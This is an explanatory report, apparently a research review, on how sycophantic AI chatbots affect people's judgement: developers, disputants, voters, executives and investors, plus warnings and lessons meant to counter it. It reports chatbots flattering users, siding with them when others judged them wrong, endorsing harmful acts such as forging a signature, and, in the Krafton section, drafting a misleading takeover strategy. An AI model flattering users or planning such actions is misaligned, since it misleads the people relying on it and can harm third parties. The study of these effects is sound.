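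The internet users in the earlier study had made the same mistakes, although the researchers had not told them that the classification came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues add that following a classification can be reasonable for doctors who know nothing about a disease. The physicians were effectively non-specialists in this task, because their medical knowledge gave them no way to know how this drug worked.

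### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who can judge a piece of work may still misjudge how much AI helped with it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task.

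Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings.

These developers could judge code well, and other developers usually reviewed their work before it went into the project. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to guess how long each task would otherwise have taken. After about 15 tasks each, their average estimate had moved only four points towards the truth.

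The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

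Developers may still overestimate the effects of AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported speedup was threefold. This is far above either measured gain, but the survey covered different people and a later period, so the gap does not directly measure error. METR's own staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any group, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind.

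### People who overrate their own skill

Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. Koch describes a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

Genuine experts also sometimes reject correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they reached the wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion. When the AI was correct, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake, and experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer.

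Confidence in one's own ability also has a benefit. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident in themselves put more effort into evaluating AI output, while those who trusted AI more put in less. This effort helps only if the person can tell good output from bad, and AI may make it harder for people to know whether they can. Koch notes that in experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, the Dunning-Kruger pattern flattened or disappeared when people used AI.

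Novices can also reject good advice. One student in Bo and colleagues' study told the corrective chatbot that the income model could not have memorised its training data because it used only six features. The chatbot explained that the model had memorised the data, but the student ignored the suggested repair and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because they thought it had been wrong about this.

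## Whether flattering advice distorts decisions

A flattering chatbot may also give users new information, so its advice could improve or worsen their decisions. In experiments on personal conflicts and political opinions, flattering chatbots made people more confident in their own positions. In an experiment on economic choices, an ordinary chatbot also favoured what users were already inclined to do, but its advice still led them away from their initial inclinations.

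### Conflicts with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

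The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives it as "49 percent more likely than a human", which sounds like a relative increase. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. A relative increase of 49% would have taken the models only to 58%. On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The paper's three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points also average about 49. The 87% covers only responses with a clear verdict, which the median model gave on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

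Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers blamed them, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

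On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who met disapproval. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI weakened these effects, although people trusted the same words more when they believed a human had written them.

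Participants rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use the AI that gave them again. They often described the AI as objective, fair or honest, and those who thought it more objective were more strongly affected. This suggests that many people did not notice the flattery. But each person in the live chats talked to only one kind of chatbot, and the researchers did not test whether people could tell a flattering chatbot from a critical one.

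Because the experiments compared approval with disapproval, the gap between the groups could mean that approval made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also had no group that went without AI, so they can't show whether consulting an approving chatbot leaves people worse off than thinking alone. Some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right, since no one established who was at fault in the real conflicts.

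### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included a neutral comparison in their study of 3,285 people. Some participants had short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with chatbots instructed to validate or challenge their views, while a control group chatted with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The first two experiments also had a group that used a chatbot with no special instructions, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

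In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that challenged their views made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

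The third experiment tested whether warm validation or one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who used the validating one ended with more extreme attitudes than people who used the challenging one. When neither supplied facts, there was no such difference. Validation did make the conversations more enjoyable. The attitude results fit Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, where warm praise showed no sign of doing more harm than badly chosen examples.

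People who talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They had discussed politics and shown the chatbot no work of their own, so this isn't direct evidence of how people judge their own plans, though a manager with a higher opinion of her intelligence might well think better of her plan too. Participants regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

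### Thirty economic choices

Conlon and Schwardmann studied how consulting an AI affects people's decisions. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of which could affect their pay. The decisions included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some conversations used a version meant to resemble ChatGPT, while others used a version with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

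The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, and on average it agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of a wider gap.

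Closer choices are not necessarily better, and most of the tasks had no right answer. On the seven that had one, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's average error by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations.

The choices moved closer together, although 82.3% of 249 surveyed experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that a sycophantic AI would push them further apart. The survey had just asked the experts about sycophancy, which may have made them think of its dangers.

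Instructing the chatbot to flatter people more removed most of the benefit, leaving the gap between their choices about the same as without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the best choice lay on a particular side. After extra flattery, the beliefs of people who leaned opposite ways moved further apart, by 0.12 standard deviations. After the ordinary chatbot, that gap narrowed slightly, if it changed at all.

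Extra flattery also seems to have been worse for calibration. On the seven tasks with right answers, the ordinary version made people more certain by 0.14 standard deviations and the more flattering one by 0.17. But the ordinary version reduced errors by 0.12, while the more flattering one reduced them by only 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the versions could be due to chance (p = 0.093).

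### Users who expect flattery

Slanted advice can bring people together if they know roughly how slanted it is. Conlon and Schwardmann describe this with a model in which the AI has an honest estimate, s, and shifts it towards the user's leaning:

message = s + βd

Here β is the size of the shift, and d is +1 for a user who leans up and −1 for one who leans down. The user subtracts the shift she expects, b, and then averages the result with her own initial view, giving the AI's corrected estimate a weight of w. If two users start a distance D apart, the gap between them changes by

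w × [2(β − b) − D].

Suppose one manager thinks a migration will take 20 hours and another thinks it will take 60, so their estimates start 40 hours apart. The chatbot's honest estimate is 50, and both managers give its corrected estimate the same weight as their own (w = 0.5).

| Actual shift | Expected shift | What the chatbot tells them | Their final estimates | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
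| 10 hours | 10 hours | 40 and 60 | 35 and 55 | 20 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 40 and 60 | 30 and 60 | 30 |
| 30 hours | 10 hours | 20 and 80 | 25 and 65 | 40 |

Managers who expect the right amount of flattery get the full benefit of the honest estimate. When managers expect none, their estimates still move closer together, because a 10-hour shift is small compared with the 40-hour gap between them. When the chatbot flatters much more than they expect, the gap stays the same, much as it did with the extra-flattering version in the experiment.

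The model also predicts that people who underestimate an AI's flattery will converge less. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often, perhaps because they had learned how much flattery to expect. But frequent users may also differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not measure how much flattery participants expected.

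People may also be better at discounting open flattery than quiet agreement. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Participants became sceptical when the chatbot complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs, but tended to find it more authentic when it changed its opinion in a neutral tone. Quiet agreement may also matter more for decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted choices better than flattering language did.

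### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared and measured.

| | Personal conflicts | Political opinions | Economic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Disapproving AI | Chat about pets | No AI |
| Main outcome | Sense of being right, intentions | Attitudes, certainty | Choices |
| Ordinary chatbot | No separate test | No significant rise in extremity | Choices moved closer |
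| Chatbot set up to approve or flatter | More sure, less willing to repair | More extreme, more certain | No clear change in choices, beliefs further apart |

The choice of comparison group matters most. Cheng and colleagues showed that an approving AI leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one does, which helps a company decide how its chatbot should behave. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with no AI, which is closer to the manager's choice of whether to consult one. An ordinary chatbot could easily be better than no AI but worse than a more critical chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's data suggest this, since people's choices converged more in conversations where the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments.

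The strength of the flattery also explains part of the difference. In Rathje and colleagues' work, standard GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, and the harm appeared with a chatbot instructed to validate users. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' results less well, because their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do. However, for the imagined conflicts, they picked dilemmas in which GPT-4o had sided with the user and human readers had not, which are the cases where sycophancy is most likely to mislead. Conlon and Schwardmann took all 30 of their tasks from an earlier study, so they did not select for cases where the AI did badly or well.

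Beliefs also seem easier to shift than choices. In the economic experiment, the extra-flattering chatbot made people's confidence diverge but not their decisions, so a study that measured only confidence would have reported harm. The letters in Cheng and colleagues' research are closer to behaviour, and they showed a large difference, but the comparison was again with disapproval.

People who already care about being right might be more open to flattery than people who have just encountered the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects on matters tied to a person's identity. The evidence for this is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval made less difference to people discussing their own conflicts than to people imagining someone else's, but the first group held a conversation while the second read a single reply, which may also have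 affected the results. The real conflicts were also fairly mild. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes situations, partly so that participants' views could change. None of these experiments varied only how much people had invested in an idea.

The studies' findings on what users want also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to disapproval, and they warn that developers therefore have little reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-flattering chatbot 0.07 points lower than the ordinary one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on five-point scales. Both results can be true if people like some flattery but do not always want more.

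To see whether their ordinary chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 74% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version. They found no significant trend since 2024. The convergence they measured is therefore probably not limited to the two models they used, at least for decisions like these. The comparison used each model's first reply to 60 standard messages about the experimental tasks, so it gives little idea of how those models respond to a business plan.

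### Praise for work the user cannot assess

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is good evidence that ordinary AI flattery does not usually distort brief decisions that people understand. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of praise for a person's own work in a field she does not know. Participants had to answer two questions about each task correctly before they could continue, and anybody could weigh many of the arguments they heard, such as the risk that a stock fund would fall within a year. The manager can't weigh an argument about database design in the same way, and she may not even recognise that an objection to her plan is serious.

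The economic tasks also attracted people who leaned both ways, so information that drew them towards the middle reduced the gap between them. But most people who show a chatbot their own plan probably lean towards thinking it good. An experiment on AI praise would have to compare people who consulted an AI about their plans with people who did not, and include both good and bad plans. Harm would appear as rising confidence in the bad plans.

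Praise is also harder to correct for. If the manager knows that a chatbot shifts its estimates by 10 hours, she can adjust them. If it calls nearly every plan excellent, she can learn little from its praise. In the earlier example, even if she knew exactly how often the chatbot praised sound and unsound plans, she could raise her estimate of the chance that the plan was sound only from 20% to 22%, so she still would not know whether to go ahead.

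Three minutes is also a short exposure to flattery. People may work on a plan with a chatbot for weeks, and in that time they may learn to discount its praise or come to depend on it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week experiment and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. However, it studied emotional support rather than the assessment of work.

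The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment were closer to the manager's position, because they were novices working on a real program, and they made almost no progress with an agreeable chatbot. But that chatbot had instructions never to correct them. An ordinary chatbot may still give the manager useful facts, such as how long it takes to copy a database of a given size, even if its opinion of her plan is of little use.

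## Executives, founders and investors

The same undeserved praise could do more damage at the top of a company, where a flawed plan may meet fewer objections. The manager's plan to move customer records probably has to get past her boss and a database engineer first. If each has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the other, a quarter of flawed plans get through. A chief executive may have no boss to convince, and staff who notice a flaw may keep quiet. If two employees each spot the flaw half the time but speak up about only one in five of the flaws they spot, each has a 10% chance of stopping the plan, and 81% of flawed plans go ahead. These numbers are invented to illustrate the difference.

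Executives also have to judge a lot of work outside their own field. Someone who rose through sales, for example, must approve legal, technical and financial proposals. But executives can pay specialists to check a proposal, and many have years of practice in discounting flattery from people. None of the experiments described here compares executives with junior staff, so the argument that executives are more exposed is based on the nature of their job.

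### Distance from the work

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, gave another reason in a May 2026 post on X, reported in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* (Angelo, 2026). Levie wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", a joking term for excessive enthusiasm, because they are far from the "last mile" of work. When they try an AI tool, he wrote, they see the "happy path", where everything goes right, and often overlook the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen for the results to last.

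Levie gives the example of someone who proudly announces that they have generated a contract. They haven't checked all the terms before it goes to the other side, or connected it to the company's past contracts. An executive who sees only the draft learns that AI can produce something that looks like a contract, but not how much work the lawyers will then have to do. Like praise, a good demonstration is weak evidence if it is almost as common for tools that will fail in daily use as for tools that will work.

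Angelo also cites a Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Of those who had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and companies cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing returns. Some executives may have cut jobs on the strength of demonstrations, before they had results. But others may have wanted to cut costs anyway and used AI to justify it, so the study does not show that AI misled anyone.

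Levie advises chief executives to use AI "a *ton*" themselves, so that they see both the benefits and the work involved. A 2025 survey by the AI company Rev, which Angelo also cites, offers some support for this, as heavy users reported three times as many hallucinations. But users can only report the mistakes they recognise. An executive who generates a contract every day but never has to negotiate or enforce one may see more contracts that look fine without learning what happens to them later.

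### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested about 300 managers and executives. Participants looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, a chip company whose shares had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

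Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the size of the changes.

| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The two groups had started with similar expectations, so consulting ChatGPT rather than peers made a difference of about $7.31 to the average forecast.

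The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because a person who forecasts $142.37 seems surer than one who forecasts $140. But decimals are at best an indirect measure of calibration, because ChatGPT may have supplied them, and a manager who copies them has not necessarily become more confident.

The accuracy result depends heavily on what happened to one share over one month. Suppose a typical first forecast was $140. The average changes would move it to $145.11 for a ChatGPT user and $137.80 for someone who talked to peers. If the price ended at $130, the ChatGPT user's error would grow from $10 to $15.11, while the other person's would shrink to $7.80. If it ended at $150, the errors would be $4.89 and $12.20, and using ChatGPT would look more helpful than talking to peers. Having 300 participants does not solve this problem, because they all forecast the same share.

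The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without advice, so it can't show how much people would have changed them anyway. It doesn't show that the peers knew more than ChatGPT either, because combining forecasts can make a group more accurate even if nobody in it understands Nvidia. Suppose two managers forecast $120 and $150, and the price ends at $130. Their errors average $15, but if they settle on $135, both are wrong by only $5.

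Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the past rise, participants may have trusted its detailed answers too much, and people in groups may have moderated their views to avoid looking naive. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data. The researchers recommend combining AI with human discussion, which is sensible, but no group in their experiment did both.

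### Optimism without anyone to flatter

ChatGPT may have raised the managers' forecasts by flattering people who already expected the price to rise, or it may have been too optimistic regardless of what they thought. Conlon and Schwardmann's model can separate the two with one more term:

message = s + m + βd

Here s is an accurate estimate, m is the model's own optimism and βd is, as before, the shift towards the user's leaning. Suppose the accurate forecast is a rise of 1%, m is one percentage point and β is half a point. A user hoping for a rise hears 2.5%, and a user expecting a fall hears 1.5%. If both correct exactly for the flattery, they arrive at 2%, still twice the accurate figure.

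In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns. For 500 randomly chosen combinations of share and month between 1926 and 2023, they gave the model ten years of monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They sent each request in a fresh session, so that no earlier conversation could suggest what the user wanted to hear.

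GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0% a month. Actual returns averaged 1.12%, and the past returns it had just been shown averaged 1.38%. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is about 27%, while 1.12% is about 14%. Part of the excess seems to come from the model's tendency not to forecast losses, but its higher forecasts were also above the historical figures.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the return 80% of the time, but its ranges contained it about 69% of the time. A range made by leaving out the top and bottom tenths of the same past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. Returns were above GPT-4o's range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time. So although its average forecast was too high, GPT-4o underestimated how often shares make very large gains.

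The model also relied too much on recent trends. Chen and colleagues took 1,283 weekly contests in which people ranked ten shares by expected performance. They gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for the same shares, without their names, and asked it to rank them. It gave the most weight to the most recent weeks. In these data, shares that had just done well tended to do worse soon afterwards, so the shares GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do slightly worse than those it ranked lower. The contestants made a similar mistake, but they reacted more strongly to losses, while GPT-4o put more weight on recent gains.

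This makes the model's own optimism a plausible explanation for the Nvidia result, since the managers were asking about a share that had risen steeply. Flattery is also possible, because a sycophantic chatbot would have raised the average forecast if most managers already expected a further rise. A better test would look separately at the managers who had expected the price to fall, since flattery should have lowered their forecasts and the model's own optimism should have raised them.

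Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, to use a statistical model and to avoid known biases, but these instructions helped only a little. The most effective prompt, which first asked the model to reflect on a study of investors' extrapolation, reduced the problem by roughly 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, notes that language models show these biases even though they have been trained on the research about them. When the researchers asked about the whole market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way as GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and their successors may do better.

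Executives are not obviously better forecasters than these models. In an earlier survey of chief financial officers, the actual return fell inside their 80% ranges only 36% of the time, according to Markus' Academy. The officers were forecasting something different, so the comparison with GPT-4o's 69% is rough. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) found that companies are also poor at forecasting their own sales. An executive might therefore get a more realistic range from an AI than from a colleague, and a range calculated from past returns might be better still.

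### Krafton and the *Subnautica 2* contract

Court records describe in unusual detail how a chief executive used ChatGPT in a business dispute. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's later revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its head, Ted Gill, in control of operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specific reasons such as fraud.

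*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, describes how Krafton's relationship with a game studio it owned broke down. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of studio revenue above $69.8 million, so until the payment reached its cap, each extra dollar of revenue would cost Krafton more than it brought in. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that releasing an early version of *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to a payment of $191.8 million. Krafton's own analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

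On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which responded that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park about the contract but kept looking for a way out of it.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force to negotiate a deal on the payment or take over the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included telling the public the dispute was about quality, locking down the studio's access to publishing platforms and preparing materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It blocked the studio from releasing the game on Steam, the main online store for its games, and falsely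 told fans in a post that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the project. On 1 July, it dismissed all three leaders.

In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract. She reinstated Gill and extended the period for earning the extra payment by the length of his absence. The two sides settled that summer and Gill left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). By then the game had sold 4 million copies in early release, and its developers were due larger bonuses than their contract required, according to *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026).

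When Kim asked about cancelling the payment, ChatGPT gave him an unwelcome answer that agreed with Park's. Kim also had a colleague who was willing to disagree with him. The ruling suggests that the difficulty arose from his asking how to proceed, rather than from flattery by the chatbot. A chatbot may answer correctly that a goal is hard to reach and then write a detailed plan for reaching it. Someone who is not a lawyer may mistake the plan's detail for evidence that it will work.

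The case does not show that ChatGPT caused Krafton's decisions. Kim was considering dismissals before he consulted it, and Krafton's legal and strategy staff helped to carry out the takeover. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The conversation about cancelling the payment was among them, so nobody can check exactly how he put the question or whether the answer included further warnings. The court was also deciding whether Krafton had broken a contract, not whether ChatGPT gave good advice. Disputes like this one can't show how often such advice helps or harms, because courts don't rule on the bad ideas that executives drop after consulting a chatbot.

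### Travis Kalanick's physics conversations

The evidence about founders is thinner. In July 2025, Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, said on the *All-In* podcast that he had been using ChatGPT and Grok to explore the edge of what is known in quantum physics. He called himself an amateur but thought he had come close to some interesting breakthroughs.

Kalanick's remarks show that a successful founder can form a high opinion of work in a field where he has no professional training. They do not establish whether the chatbots flattered him, because he described his own impression rather than quoting their answers. They also do not establish whether his ideas were wrong, because he gave no result for physicists to test. A physicist would need to read the conversations to judge either point.

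Kalanick's remarks and the Reddit post by the founder who fed ChatGPT bad ideas are anecdotes. Otis and colleagues' experiment with Kenyan business owners did not measure praise.

### Investors who use AI to assess companies

Many investors now use AI to research companies. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 retail investors, people who invest their own money, in which nearly half already used generative AI. In an Investing.com survey of US retail investors, the figure was nearly two-thirds by April 2026 (press release, *Nearly two-thirds of retail investors now use AI to inform investment decisions*, 2026). The two surveys may have defined AI use differently, so the increase is uncertain. *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (CAQ, 2026) reports that a majority of US institutional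 investors, such as funds, use AI in their work.

These surveys are much weaker evidence about whether AI improves investors' judgement. In the Investing.com survey, 65% of AI users said it had improved their performance. But an investor who gains 15% with AI's help in a year when the market rises 18% may feel successful while doing worse than the market. The developers in METR's first experiment similarly believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

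Not all investors trust AI, either. Janus Henderson's *Investor Survey* (2026) questioned 1,000 affluent Americans and found that they lacked confidence in AI-generated investment advice. Both this survey and Investing.com's come from companies with an interest in the results. Investing.com provides tools for people who choose their own investments, and Janus Henderson is an asset manager that presents its findings to financial advisers.

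Trading data avoid the problem of self-reports. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) found that greater use of generative AI was associated with more signs of informed trading, meaning trades by people who know something the price does not yet reflect. This suggests AI may help some investors find or understand useful information, but it is only an association. Investors may consult AI most when a company has just released important news, and informed trading could rise then anyway.

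Ecker and colleagues also found that shares tended to do unusually well on days when the AI's answers about them were more positive, particularly when users rated the answers favourably. The answers may have contained useful information, or they may have reflected price rises from earlier that day. Users might also have rated the answers favourably because they held shares that were rising.

The benefits probably vary between investors. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, which draws on 1.7 million queries to an AI platform, reports that some users can get more value from the platform than others, although users may learn through use. That fits the Kenyan experiment, where owners received similar advice but followed different suggestions.

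None of these studies measures whether an AI's favourable opinion of a company leads investors to pay too much for it. Researchers could test this by giving investors the accounts of real but unnamed companies, letting half of the investors consult an AI, and comparing their valuations with what the companies went on to earn. The sample would have to include companies that later failed, because undeserved praise for those would cost investors most.

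## Warnings, lessons and practice with scored predictions

The easiest way for a company to deal with undeserved praise from chatbots is to warn its staff about it. With more effort, it can teach them how chatbots behave, or have them write down predictions and check the results. All three methods are meant to change the user rather than the chatbot. They help the manager only if they make her less sure of bad plans without making her equally unsure of good ones.

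### Warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The experiment varied only the banner above the chat. The table gives the change compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

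| Content of the banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may also agree with users who are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Such agreement also harms relationships and well-being | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two banners about sycophancy reduced people's trust in the chatbot, their belief in its objectivity and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no banner had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

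The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. Several of the intervals extend beyond that, so the banners may have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. If ratings on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed figure), even the most favourable end of the intervals would be a change of 0.3 points. By comparison, in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves a full point more in the right than those who talked to a disapproving one.

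One possible explanation is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Another is that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a more familiar notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases and then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other possible diagnosis was correct. Those who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The confidence interval is so wide that the notice could have halved or doubled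 the odds of a change. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little influence for a warning to reduce. And because the researchers made every case ambiguous, a change of diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake.

*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

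Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI errors, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. But in one study it cites, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because the manager would know where to look in her plan if a notice said that the chatbot often leaves out backup steps, whereas a notice that it can make mistakes applies equally to every line. But someone who knows databases would have to write the more specific notice and update it when the model changed.

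### Short lessons

A lesson can warn people that a chatbot makes mistakes and also explain why. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. 19 Estonian high school students read this text, and another 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then decided whether to accept each of ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

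| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted a correct answer | 63.2% | 80.9% |

The lesson made students significantly more likely to reject correct answers, while the fall in overreliance could easily be due to chance. If anything, the students became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Those who read the introduction were 1.45 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, compared with 1.30 times for those who read the lesson. Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Students who spent more time on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent more time on correct answers also rejected more of them.

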